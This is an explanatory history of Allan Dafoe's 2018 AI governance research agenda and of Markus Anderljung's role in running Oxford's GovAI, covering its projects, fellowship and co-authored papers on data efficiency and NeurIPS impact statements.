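# Markus Anderljung, Allan Dafoe and the early GovAI research agenda

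## The Governance of AI Program and Dafoe's 2018 research agenda

AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use advanced artificial intelligence. One of the first research groups in the field formed at the University of Oxford in 2017 under Allan Dafoe, a political scientist. *AI Governance* (2018), his research agenda of about fifty pages, laid out the field's questions. Markus Anderljung joined the group in 2018 as a project manager. He helped run it, wrote several papers with Dafoe, and later led its policy work, proposing specific rules for the developers of the most capable AI.

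### The people and the group

The group's first home was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024) tells its history as an insider in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and admits that his account is not unbiased. The institute began with the ethics of human enhancement and turned towards AI after 2010. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), on the danger of machines far more capable than people, brought it attention and money. Its researchers came to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely raised separate problems. Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a program on these problems. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and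 declined to renew its last contracts.

Dafoe came to AI from the study of war. Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed him in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an episode of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He recalled that he was interested in AI as an undergraduate and began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, where he wrote a master's thesis on technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change more than societies steer technology. One of its cases was nineteenth-century Japan, which tried to keep its old order but could not once an American fleet arrived. He concluded that military and economic competition limits the kind of society a people can choose, an idea that reappears in the agenda. He then moved to political science. His publication list includes a 2012 Berkeley dissertation on reputation and war, and papers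 on why liberal countries seldom fight one another. As a professor at Yale, he used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines could not yet beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that could beat them. Dafoe had planned to wait until he had tenure before working on AI, but he contacted Bostrom instead.

Anderljung took a bachelor's and a master's degree in the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, according to 80,000 Hours. He tells the rest in *Fireside Chat*, a conversation with Ben Garfinkel, a colleague from the group. As a student he took up effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. He graduated in 2016, returned to Sweden and became a management consultant; Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung* gives the post as Senior Consultant at EY Sweden.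 He then headed Effective Altruism Sweden for about a year before looking for work abroad. He saw his selling point as being "a management consultant who understands the research", and he applied to several organisations that might need someone for operations and recruitment. AI governance was just one of several areas that seemed useful to him.

The group now called GovAI lists as its forerunners a Yale research group on the global politics of AI, started in 2016, and FHI's Governance of AI Program at Oxford, started in 2017. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) announced that the program had become the Center for the Governance of AI, partly to signal its growth. The center left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit.

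Its early funding came mostly from philanthropists worried about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320 to pay for two research assistants, travel and Dafoe's year in Oxford. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* dates the award to July 2017. Open Philanthropy also gave £323,646 directly to Oxford for the same line of research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funds work on AI risk, gave $276,000. Its record of the grant, *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), lists four lines of work, largely in international politics: Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI firms, ways of verifying agreements on AI, and the properties of AI systems that might guide states. The biggest sum, £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, went to FHI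 as a whole. Sandberg reports that much of it stayed unspent because the faculty limited hiring.

### The problem Dafoe posed

Dafoe finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. According to Sandberg, the launch of the program and the agenda together gave the field "a name, a plan, and a home".

Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that would best secure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Because he frames the problem as global, the whole document leans towards relations between states. He pairs the field with AI safety. Safety researchers deal with the technical side of how AI works, while governance researchers deal with the people who build and use it, and with the incentives, time, training and organisations those people need to do it well.

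Dafoe illustrates the problem with a scenario set a year in the future. A leading AI lab sees signs of profound progress, and its staff conclude that with a big push they could, in 6 to 24 months, reach new superhuman capabilities in "strategic domains": lie detection, mapping and manipulating social networks, cyber-operations, reading intelligence images, persuasion, science, and perhaps AI research itself. In this scenario, we know that breakthroughs are likely, but not which capability will come first, whether several modest ones could add up to something transformative, how hard it is to build such a system safely, or what plan for releasing it would leave the world better off. Dafoe sees governance research as preparation for this moment and for every other high-stakes consequence of advanced AI.

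Dafoe calls the scenario "not implausible" but doesn't give it a probability. The closest he comes to evidence is a survey of AI researchers that he helped run. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that machines would surpass humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two. Dafoe warns against relying on these numbers, because people who build AI have no proven skill at forecasting it. But he argued in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that a risk nobody can confidently rule out deserves some research effort.

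Dafoe sees four ways in which advanced AI could bring catastrophe:

- Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could make totalitarian rule robust, and could tip democracies into it.
- Great powers could stumble or be tempted into war, possibly nuclear war, because AI gave one side a first-strike advantage or sped up a crisis beyond human control.
- Someone could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values. The result might be extinction, and the danger is probably much greater if labs or countries are racing, since safety work takes time and money.
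- Competition could wear away what people care about, as each actor gave up more of its own values in order to keep its power and wealth.

All four are externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. Dafoe writes that the right institutions are "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for handling the risks. This is a strong claim, given that he elsewhere treats the technical difficulty of safety as unknown, and he gives little argument for it.

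The agenda's central term is transformative AI, meaning "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Dafoe explains in a footnote that he deliberately chose a middle definition. Some writers reserve the term for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, while others apply it to any reshuffling of an industry. A wide definition lets researchers join the broader conversation about AI, most of which concerns smaller effects, but it may distract them from the largest ones. He thinks a middle definition also keeps them alert to small beginnings, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. His definition is vague, however, because he gives no measure of "radical". A public description of GovAI's work from this period instead used the narrow definition that Dafoe had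 declined, explaining transformative AI as systems whose long-term impact may be as profound as the industrial revolution.

### The technical landscape

Dafoe sorts the field's questions into three clusters and explains them through the analogy of building a new city. The *technical landscape* corresponds to the builders' materials and constraints, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* corresponds to the different aims of developers, residents and businesses, how they could end up harming one another, and what strategies might help them cooperate. *AI ideal governance* corresponds to working out the master plan, including what infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city and which plan everyone could agree on.

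Dafoe begins the first cluster by asking whether AI will improve gradually, one ability at a time, or suddenly and across the board. He puts this question first because a sudden, general advance would make much of the other work he proposes unproductive. For example, there would be little point in studying the order in which capabilities arrive if they all arrived at once.

One reason to expect jumps is that progress depends on several inputs that are of little use without each other. Dafoe gives a toy formula in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs, f(X, Y, Z) = MIN(X, Y, Z). He does not label the inputs, but X could stand for algorithms, Y for computing power and Z for data.

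If X = 0, Y = 1 and Z = 1, progress is MIN(0, 1, 1) = 0, however good the computers and the data. X is the bottleneck, and raising it to 1 brings progress to MIN(1, 1, 1) = 1. If instead X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 1, progress is again 0, and the unused data are an overhang. Raising X alone achieves nothing, since MIN(1, 0, 1) is still 0. Once Y also rises to 1, progress reaches 1 without anyone having gathered more data. A bottleneck is thus the last necessary input to arrive, and an overhang is a necessary input that was already available. A large overhang is worrying because a change in one input can then cause a large jump in progress. If Y and Z are both 5, raising X from 0 to 5 raises progress from 0 to 5.

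Dafoe gave real-world examples in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. If someone found an algorithm for general intelligence that could run on a laptop, the world would go from having no such systems to many millions on existing hardware. Training a system also took vastly more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same machines to run perhaps ten million copies. The internet was an overhang of data because it held a mass of text that no machine could yet understand. These examples don't show that a jump will come. In the agenda, Dafoe cites sceptics, among them the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and grants that technological progress tends to be gradual, piecemeal and uneven.

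A second question in the cluster is how much performance improves with more computing power, data or training time. A third concerns what Dafoe calls the "safety production function", or how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, talent, computing power or testing time. He distinguishes three views of how much preventing catastrophe adds to the cost of developing a system: perhaps 1 to 10% on the easy view, 10 to 100% on the medium view, and more than 100% on the hard view. If safety is cheap, or if a small lead over rivals brings little reward, the world can probably manage without radical new institutions. If safety is expensive and the leader gets most of the reward, governance becomes much harder.

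### Regulation and international security

The second cluster, AI politics, covers domestic affairs, the world economy and war. Dafoe asks, for instance, whether surveillance and autonomous weapons would make dictatorships more durable. Dictators have so far needed the consent of soldiers and officers to repress a population, and machines could remove that check. He also asks whether AI will produce a global oligopoly, and whether governments will respond with "AI nationalism", each supporting its own national champion.

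The agenda covers regulation in a single paragraph, section 4.3, which also covers public opinion and fills less than a page. International security, including races and verification, gets about six pages. Most of the paragraph is about the public. Dafoe recalls that popular feeling led to bans on genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, and that the launch of Sputnik in 1957 changed American technology policy within months, although the Eisenhower administration had tried to play down the satellite's importance. He suggests surveys built around imagined scenarios, and studies of groups who have already experienced events such as a sudden loss of jobs. He also asks what public reactions might produce "overly reactive policy and regulation", and whether taxing or regulating AI companies could become a campaign issue, as already seemed to be happening in Europe. He treats regulation as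 something an alarmed public might bring about, perhaps badly, and does not ask what a good rule for an AI developer would contain or who should enforce it.

One reason Dafoe gives for giving little space to this part of the field is that questions of domestic and mass politics are generally less relevant if very advanced AI arrives soon, within ten years or so. He does address control over developers, listing whistleblower protection and technical checks on systems among the arrangements that might follow from a better understanding of safety. But he discusses standards and enforcement most fully in the pages on security, where the rules apply mainly to states.

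Dafoe's agenda defines a technology race as a contest with large gains from being ahead of the others, which gives each racer reason to sacrifice other things, including safety and openness, for a better chance of the lead. Advanced AI may need a high degree of caution before anyone deploys it, and competitors under such pressure will choose too little. Dafoe finds it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller, but he wants the idea tested and cites an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. If close races are the dangerous ones, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading, which would mean closing off research that scientists were then publishing freely.

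How might states avoid such a race, or end one? Dafoe conjectures that cooperation is likelier under six conditions:

1. The parties see a strong shared interest in an agreement.
2. They already trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance would consist of.
4. Others can verify compliance easily, publicly and fast.
5. A party that keeps its word risks little if another breaks it.
6. The temptation to break it is otherwise low.

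He judges AI unpromising on the last four. He is more hopeful about the first, if governments come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to everyone's existence, and about the second, because China and the West were then on fairly cooperative terms by the standards of past arms races. His view of the second is hard to reconcile with his section on the world economy, which mentions the American trade war with China and the dispute over technology behind it.

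Dafoe describes four kinds of international body for enforcement, each stronger than the last. The first would only set safety standards, and he thinks it feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing". The second would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would take over the dangerous technology and hold a monopoly on it, as American planners proposed for nuclear materials in 1946 in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, which failed. Dafoe noted a weakness in this parallel in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. The nuclear planners could identify the steps in the fuel cycle that no country needed unless it wanted a bomb, so they knew which sites to control, but an AI system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one.

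### Ideal governance, and what Dafoe left open

In the third cluster, Dafoe sets rivalry aside and asks what people would build if they could cooperate, what different publics, governments and companies want from AI, and which arrangement for keeping the world stable would infringe least on freedom. He sees a tension between the principles of security and autonomy. Safety might require central control over AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects with the power to shut them down, but an institution with that much power could become tyrannical. He would like to settle some matters early, while the stakes are low. For example, people may agree to share the wealth from AI before they know who will receive it, whereas the winners would have less reason to agree afterward. The cluster takes up four pages, and Dafoe calls it the least developed in the document and in the field.

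The preface to Dafoe's agenda consists mainly of disclaimers, and the first is that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks. Dafoe chose this focus because risks are often more urgent than opportunities and less likely to be dealt with by the market, and because he is writing for scholars, officials and donors who give priority to extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists. The focus need not mean that extreme outcomes are probable, or even that they matter most. Smaller and nearer harms get less room than they would in a survey for a general audience. Dafoe also warns that the text can feel like a "firehose" and that it covers subjects beyond his expertise.

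In the disclaimer with the largest consequences, headed "No single focus", Dafoe declines to say which questions deserve priority. He calls this a deliberate choice, because although he could advise a given person, a community of researchers should spread out across different questions. Each researcher should consider whether a question is important, tractable and neglected, and whether it suits their skills and interests. A question is important if it bears on an urgent policy decision or might change the overall understanding of the problem, tractable if the researcher can see a definite way to approach it, and neglected if answering it would bring nobody direct profit or power. If these criteria don't settle the choice, he advises people to begin with whatever interests them most. He had told Wiblin and Harris much the same, adding that nobody yet knew which core problems were precise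 enough to focus on.

Dafoe does give some indication of his priorities. He introduces international security in the overview with the words "potentially most importantly", and the page counts suggest the same emphasis. But the agenda is so broad that a later paper on almost any aspect of AI and society would fall within it, so a match between the agenda and GovAI's later work is weak evidence that one led to the other.

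Dafoe wrote most of the agenda, with substantial help on several parts, and thanks 39 people by name. They include Bostrom, Garfinkel, the AI researcher Dario Amodei, and Jade Leung, who would soon share GovAI's project management with Anderljung. Anderljung is not on the list. GovAI's report for 2018 describes him as a recent hire, so he probably arrived too late to contribute much to the agenda.

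## Running the program: Anderljung's role and GovAI's priorities, 2018 to 2020

### Anderljung's duties

Anderljung joined just as Dafoe was trying to build a larger organisation around the agenda. In its report for 2018, GovAI counted him and Jade Leung together as 1.5 full-time project managers, without giving the split. Anderljung announced the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, signing as "GovAI Head of Operations & Policy Engagement". By September 2020 he was calling himself a project manager. The earlier title is weak evidence that he did much policy work at first, because in 2020 he described that work as still in its early stages.

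The fullest account of his duties comes from a forum thread in which he took readers' questions while GovAI was hiring a second project manager. Anderljung (2020), in *AMA*, divided his work into seven parts:

- Operations covered budgets, fundraising, contracts, visas, the office and the website, with help from FHI's central staff.
- Team management meant regular check-ins and helping people to be productive.
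- Recruitment included running hiring rounds, supervising some junior researchers, and getting to know people GovAI might want to hire later.
- Outreach consisted of talks and events, including a series of webinars.
- Research management ranged from checking that a project was on course to giving detailed feedback, deciding where to publish, and sometimes co-writing.
- Policy engagement consisted mainly of looking out for unusually valuable opportunities.
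- Strategy meant deciding with Dafoe and the team what GovAI should spend its time on.

He expected the new manager to start with operations, recruitment and events, and to move into research management and policy after learning the field. His own job may have grown the same way.

In the thread, Anderljung named five lines of work in which he had been "especially involved", and credited other people with leading four of them. For example, Baobao Zhang led the surveys of the public and of AI researchers, and Stefan Torges led GovAI's submission to the European Commission on its plans for AI. He named no leader for the fifth, a study of how societies had governed earlier powerful technologies. In a comment collected in *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he had been involved "in some capacity" with most of GovAI's publications over the previous year and a half. His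 own accounts suggest a wide but mostly supporting role in the research. He thought a good research manager should enjoy dabbling in many questions, be better at ideas and feedback than at detailed work, and not mind being a background figure.

### Growth and the first fellowship

GovAI grew by about two researchers a year. The figures below come from its reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020.

| Year | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators | Outputs, by GovAI's count |
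|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | no figure | over 10 |
| 2019 | 7 | 16 | 1 major report, 9 academic publications, 4 op-eds, 1 doctoral thesis |
| 2020 | 9 | 21 | 2 major reports, 15 academic publications, 1 syllabus, 5 op-eds or blog posts |

The output figures overstate the growth somewhat because GovAI listed five papers twice, first in 2019, when a conference accepted them, and again in 2020, when they came out.

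In *Fireside Chat*, a conversation with Garfinkel, Anderljung said he spent much of his time on recruiting. He was especially hopeful about the GovAI Fellowship, which gave people three months to research a question in the field. In 2019, its first year, the fellowship received over 250 applications and had five fellows that summer. Anderljung planned on ten fellows a year. He thought the field had failed since 2016 to build institutions that gave newcomers a clear way in, and that the fellowship could be one.

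Anderljung wrote on the forum that many more talented people wanted to work at GovAI than it could take on. The Oxford faculty's limits on hiring at FHI may partly explain why it couldn't take on more.

### Choosing questions and training researchers

New fellows often began by writing down at least five research ideas and rating them for "fit, importance, excitement, tractability". These criteria are close to those in Dafoe's agenda, but leave out neglectedness. The agenda may have shaped how people at GovAI chose their questions, but importance and tractability are also standard criteria in effective altruism, which Anderljung and Dafoe both knew well.

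Anderljung also advised forum readers to decide at the start what kind of piece they were writing, because reworking it in another style can take up to 20 hours. He told them to outline early, discuss their ideas with others, and aim for one excellent paper over several mediocre ones, since a few pieces probably account for most of the impact. He suggested that beginners help with a senior researcher's existing agenda, which is much easier than persuading a senior researcher to help with their own. A beginner who followed this advice at GovAI would have worked on questions that interested Dafoe and his senior colleagues, whether or not those questions were in GovAI's research agenda.

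He also thought the movement's researchers neglected some useful work because it bored them. Many liked conceptually hard problems, so few collected long series of data, wrote rigorous historical case studies, or became experts on a country such as China. He gave the example of a survey he was helping with, which asked researchers the same questions about the future of AI that they had answered in 2016.

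Garfinkel told Anderljung about a different worry, that too few people were working out what exactly the risk from AI was. Newcomers tended to assume that insiders had already settled this in unpublished documents, so they picked narrower topics. He called November 2018 a low point. By then, many people had given up the picture in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which advanced AI arrives within days or weeks, but they had published little about their new reasons for concern. The agenda had come out less than three months earlier and, if Garfinkel was right, its long list of questions had not supplied the missing argument.

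### GovAI's work compared with the agenda

Dafoe sorted some of the group's projects for a conference in Puerto Rico. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) used the agenda's three clusters and added a fourth heading, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term action. Of the eleven projects on his slides, three came under the technical landscape, six under politics, one under ideal governance and one under policy.

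The main work GovAI listed for 2019 and 2020 falls into much the same categories, though several items could go in more than one row.

| Heading | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | effects of AI that learns from less data | long-run economic growth; ways to share data while protecting privacy |
| AI politics | US public opinion; offense-defense balance; export controls; China's AI strategy | strategic assets; antitrust and national security; companies' intellectual property; China syllabus |
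| Ideal governance | whether to centralise international AI governance | public policy for superintelligent AI |
| Policy | technical standards; windfall clause | submission to the European Commission; guide to impact statements |

The politics row has the most entries. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied the offense-defense balance, meaning how far a technology favours attackers or defenders. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment helped the attacker at first, then the defender once both sides were spending enough. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI. In a talk at Oxford with the philosopher Carina Prunkl, Dafoe reported that respondents put most trust in university researchers and the military to develop AI in the public interest. Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued that export controls are a poor tool for keeping a national lead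 in AI unless governments use them carefully. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe asked what makes an asset "strategic", meaning that it deserves attention at the top of the state.

Of the eleven formal publications from 2019 (the major report, the papers and the thesis), seven fit best under politics. Roughly half of the 2020 publications on AI do too. Dafoe said in the Oxford talk that most of the group's work had been on politics, especially international security. The agenda has the same emphasis.

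GovAI still produced little work on ideal governance. The closest work, listed under policy, was on the windfall clause, a proposal that AI developers promise in advance to share a large part of their profits if those ever reach an extreme level, such as a trillion dollars a year. The clusters with more work also had gaps. GovAI's main lists for the two years include no study of what a developer gives up for safety, although much of the agenda depends on that, and none devoted to whether AI would make dictatorships more durable. OpenAI led the main report on checking developers' claims about their systems, whose 59 authors included three GovAI researchers and six affiliates. Dafoe's slides mention a historical project with Waqar Zaidi on the international control of powerful technologies, but neither list includes a publication from it.

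Work on regulation consisted largely of responses to two government consultations, one American and one European, and a report by Zhang on public opinion. In 2020, Anderljung wanted more expertise in areas including institutional design, forecasting, and turning research into policy proposals, such as a plan for monitoring computing power. He told Garfinkel that he didn't think the field yet had fairly solid advice for a company that asked what research it should publish or how to hold itself to its own principles, and that he wanted it to have such advice within a few years.

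The heavy share of politics is only weak evidence that the agenda steered the group, because the agenda is broad enough to match many kinds of work. The dates weaken the inference further. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris in a 2018 interview that almost a dozen people were already working on AI governance while he was still writing a document that "systematizes the questions". The paper on the offense-defense balance existed as a manuscript in 2018. The agenda may therefore partly describe what Dafoe's colleagues were already doing, although his 2017 draft could also have guided them.

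Dafoe's own interests offer another explanation, since he is a scholar of war and co-wrote many of the papers. Four of the seventeen formal publications that GovAI listed for 2020 are not about AI, and Dafoe is an author of all four. Two concern coercion between states, one argues that women's suffrage made democracies more peaceful, and one deals with tracing genetically engineered pathogens. A project that someone began because of a question in the agenda would be better evidence of the agenda's influence. GovAI says on its website that the agenda "helped define and shape" the field, but this is the group's description of its own work, and it concerns the field more than the choice of projects at Oxford.

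### Dafoe's case for breadth

In a September 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, which won a prize on the forum, Dafoe explained why he wanted such a broad program. He distinguished three perspectives on advanced AI. From the *superintelligence* perspective, the main concern is one or a few AI agents vastly more capable than people, which could escape human control. From the *ecology* perspective, a great variety of systems, some more like services or companies than agents, together come to outdo humans at important tasks. From the *general purpose technology* perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems could change wages, surveillance and the balance of military power.

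Which of the three views people hold affects where they should work. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should focus on the few groups likely to build it and help them do so safely. On the other two views, danger could arise in many more scenarios, and existing governments, markets and armies are more likely to decide the outcome, so more kinds of expertise are useful.

These two perspectives also make it easier to see what Dafoe calls structural risk. People usually divide the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, and in both cases someone could have prevented the harm by being better motivated or more careful. Dafoe's counterexample is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any single culprit. AI could similarly make nuclear war more likely if better sensors and cyberweapons left each side less sure that its weapons would survive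 a first strike. Anderljung agreed with Dafoe, and told forum readers that most AI risk was probably structural.

Dafoe's second argument in the essay is for a *field-building model*, in which research is valuable mainly because it trains people, brings in other disciplines, and gives thoughtful experts the standing and connections to advise whoever makes the important decisions. He prefers this to the *product model*, in which a study is valuable because it answers a specific question, as vaccine research is valuable because it yields a vaccine. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from field-building and the rest from the written answers. He still thinks most researchers should concentrate on doing good research, since that is how they gain skill and reputation.

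Dafoe doesn't show how he reached 80%, and the figure suited his case because he was running an organisation that recruited and trained researchers. His main support for it is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see some of the dangers early. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on personalities, espionage and technical details that nobody could have planned for decades ahead. Dafoe concludes that a blueprint for controlling AI written many years in advance is almost certain to fail, and that the planners' experience will be worth more than the plan. The example is a good argument against early blueprints but a weaker one against written work in general, because the experts' main contribution in 1946 was a written plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Dafoe allows for this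 in a footnote, saying that the product model becomes more suitable as a problem grows clearer and more urgent.

If he is right about the 80%, counting GovAI's papers leaves out most of what the program was trying to produce, and the fellowship was a larger part of its work than one would guess from its five places.

Dafoe concludes from this uncertainty that the field needs a "broad and diverse portfolio" of expertise. He compares it to a metropolis with close ties to computer science, social science and government, rather than an isolated island. He admits that this makes it harder to set priorities, because a person who gives some weight to every area has many more options to compare. He does little to compare them in the essay, beyond calling the international control of AI one of the most important problems. In GovAI's report for 2020 he cited the same argument and acknowledged that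 the group's work covered "only a small fraction of the problem space".

### Objections to the essay

Dafoe had written in an essay that intense competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety and people to sacrifice other values. On the Future of Humanity Institute's page for the essay, one reader objected that competition often improves safety, since buyers of cars and baby products will pay more for it. The reader agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but only because an unsafe system endangers people who never bought it. Another reader noted that carmakers took decades to make seat belts standard. Someone replied that few customers had wanted them, and that only 2% of Ford buyers had paid $27 for the option.

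Dafoe replied in 2022 or later. He granted that competitors will provide whatever safety helps them win, and said his argument concerned safety beyond that. He defined competitive pressure as how much a developer's chance of winning rises with each extra unit of effort while its rival's effort stays the same. A lab has a strong reason to take a month from safety testing if the extra work would raise its chance from 50% to 60%, but a weak one if it is so far behind that its chance would rise only from 5% to 5.1%. A lab may therefore take on more danger even when it alone would suffer from an accident. Dafoe's reply answers the claim that competition is harmless without risk to outsiders, because each racer's effort also lowers the other's chance, and both put in more than is good for them jointly. He agreed that risk to outsiders can make the result much worse.

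The second objection was to the field itself. Pongo, in *All of Pongo's Comments + Replies*, asked why a government project to build superintelligence and a policy to protect equality from ordinary AI should belong to one category. The essay was Dafoe's, but Anderljung, one of the people Dafoe thanked for specific input, replied. He argued that the two problems call for overlapping knowledge, such as the history of nuclear weapons, and that it was too early to specialise because nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing. Pongo doubted that people could learn much about inequality from nuclear history. Anderljung conceded that someone preparing for a superintelligence project should not start by studying how AI might affect inequality, but he thought the two problems could still share a name while people in the field defined sub-fields over time.

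Pongo then suggested that AI governance might mean all the non-technical work on AI risk. Anderljung called this "basically my favourite definition", but he found a negative definition unsatisfying and offered a longer one about institutions, incentives and managing the transition to advanced AI. Pongo agreed that a name for the non-technical work was useful, but still doubted that any positive definition would pick out the same set of problems.

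## The research Anderljung and Dafoe did together, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, Anderljung and Dafoe co-wrote a paper on the economics of data, two pieces on a conference's ethics rule, and a survey of machine-learning researchers. Each had several authors, and neither Anderljung nor Dafoe was listed first. The two wrote a short chapter on their own, "The Rapid Growth of the AI Governance Field", which GovAI lists as part of a review of 2019 by 50 experts. Anderljung also worked on GovAI's advice to the European Commission, but no document shows that Dafoe contributed to it beyond directing the group.

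### What happens when AI needs less data

Aaron Tucker, a computer scientist at Cornell, worked on the data paper as a GovAI summer fellow. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if machine learning became more data-efficient, meaning that systems performed better with the same amount of data. They concluded that it is only partly right to expect this to help newcomers by reducing the protection from competition that large AI firms get from their huge stores of data.

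The argument starts from a curve, f(d), which gives a system's performance when its developer has an amount of data d. It assumes that more data always helps, but that beyond some point each addition helps less. Better data efficiency then has the same effect as giving every developer extra data. The extra may be a fixed amount, f(d + c), as when a developer first trains a system on data from a different problem, or a multiple, f(a × d), as when better sensors make each record more informative.

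When AI systems become more data-efficient, developers need less data to reach a given level of performance, so more of them can reach it (the *access effect*). A developer who uses the same amount of data as before gets a better system (the *performance effect*).

An example with made-up numbers shows how the two effects can work against each other. Suppose a system trained on d thousand records does a task correctly with probability d / (d + 100). A small firm has 100 thousand records and a large firm has 900 thousand. A new method then doubles the value of every record.

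| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy after | 67% | 95% |
| Average successes before an error, before | 1 | 9 |
| Average successes before an error, after | 2 | 18 |

Anyone can now reach 90% accuracy with 450,000 records instead of 900,000, which is the access effect. The accuracy gap between the firms also shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28. But the gap in successes before an error grows from 8 to 16. If customers will only buy a system that averages at least 15 successes before an error, the large firm can now sell its system, while the small firm still can't.

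Tucker and colleagues make the same point with a system that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, which raises the average number of successes before a failure from 99 to 999. They add that large firms might also gain more because a 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users, and because the firms with the most data often have the most customers and products. In a winner-take-all market, greater efficiency would change nothing if all the firms had the same algorithms, since they would stay in the same order. The paper shows that market concentration could rise, but it has no data on actual firms and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

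The effect on misuse is also uncertain. Fake videos of real people would be much less disruptive if making one took thousands of hours of footage, but a system from 2019 needed as few as 32 frames. When a capability requires less data, more people with malicious aims can get hold of it, but so can more defenders. A program that finds security flaws helps attackers, but it also helps companies fix their software before release. The net effect depends on which side improves faster and on how many people adopt the defences, a question that Garfinkel and Dafoe had studied for cyberattacks.

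The effect on privacy depends largely on how valuable one more record is to a firm that already has many. Tucker and colleagues argue that adding a fixed amount of data lowers this value and that multiplying the data raises it. The second claim doesn't hold in general. In the illustration, another thousand records would have added 0.25 percentage points to the small firm's accuracy before the new method, but would add only 0.22 after it, because the firm has moved to a flatter part of the curve. Tucker and colleagues do leave the overall direction of the effect open. They add that privacy could suffer even if firms had less reason to collect new data, because the data they already held would reveal more. For example, a firm might need fewer records to predict that a customer was pregnant, and would be more reluctant to delete them.

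Greater data efficiency could make systems less robust, because small datasets may contain few unusual cases. A developer who needs a thousand examples rather than a million is less likely to collect rare ones, and may release a system that has never encountered them. The paper recommends that developers deliberately add such cases to their tests. Greater efficiency could also help safety, because some methods of supervising AI depend on human feedback, which is among the most expensive kinds of data.

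The model leaves out the cost of computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) later addressed that subject, and its acknowledgements credit Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe with introducing many of its ideas. The data paper is also closely related to a question in Dafoe's agenda about how much performance improves with more data or computing power.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

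The second project began with a new rule at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In early 2020 the organisers told authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work. A forum post, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, quotes the rule, which covered ethical aspects and future consequences for society, "both positive and negative". The organisers said that machine learning was increasingly affecting society, so researchers should consider harmful uses and failures as well as useful products.

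Authors received little official help with this unfamiliar task. Carolyn Ashurst, Anderljung, Carina Prunkl, Jan Leike, Yarin Gal, Toby Shevlane and Dafoe therefore wrote *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* for computer scientists who had to meet the requirement. GovAI reported over 14,000 views, while the conference received about 12,000 abstracts. The guide evidently met a demand, though views alone don't show whether it improved anyone's statement.

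Most of the same people then considered whether the requirement was a good idea. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), Prunkl, Ashurst, Anderljung, Helena Webb, Leike and Dafoe compared it with older ways of overseeing research.

In support of the requirement, they argue that researchers know their own methods well and can often see possible uses and technical weaknesses before anyone else. If researchers write these down early, other researchers can look for remedies and governments have more time to respond. Statements from a whole conference could also show where the field agrees or disagrees about a risk. Writing them might also lead some researchers to choose different projects.

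The case against rests partly on a British experiment in which a public funding body asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their research. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Applicants later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Computer scientists seem likely to have the same difficulty, especially if they work on general methods with thousands of possible uses.

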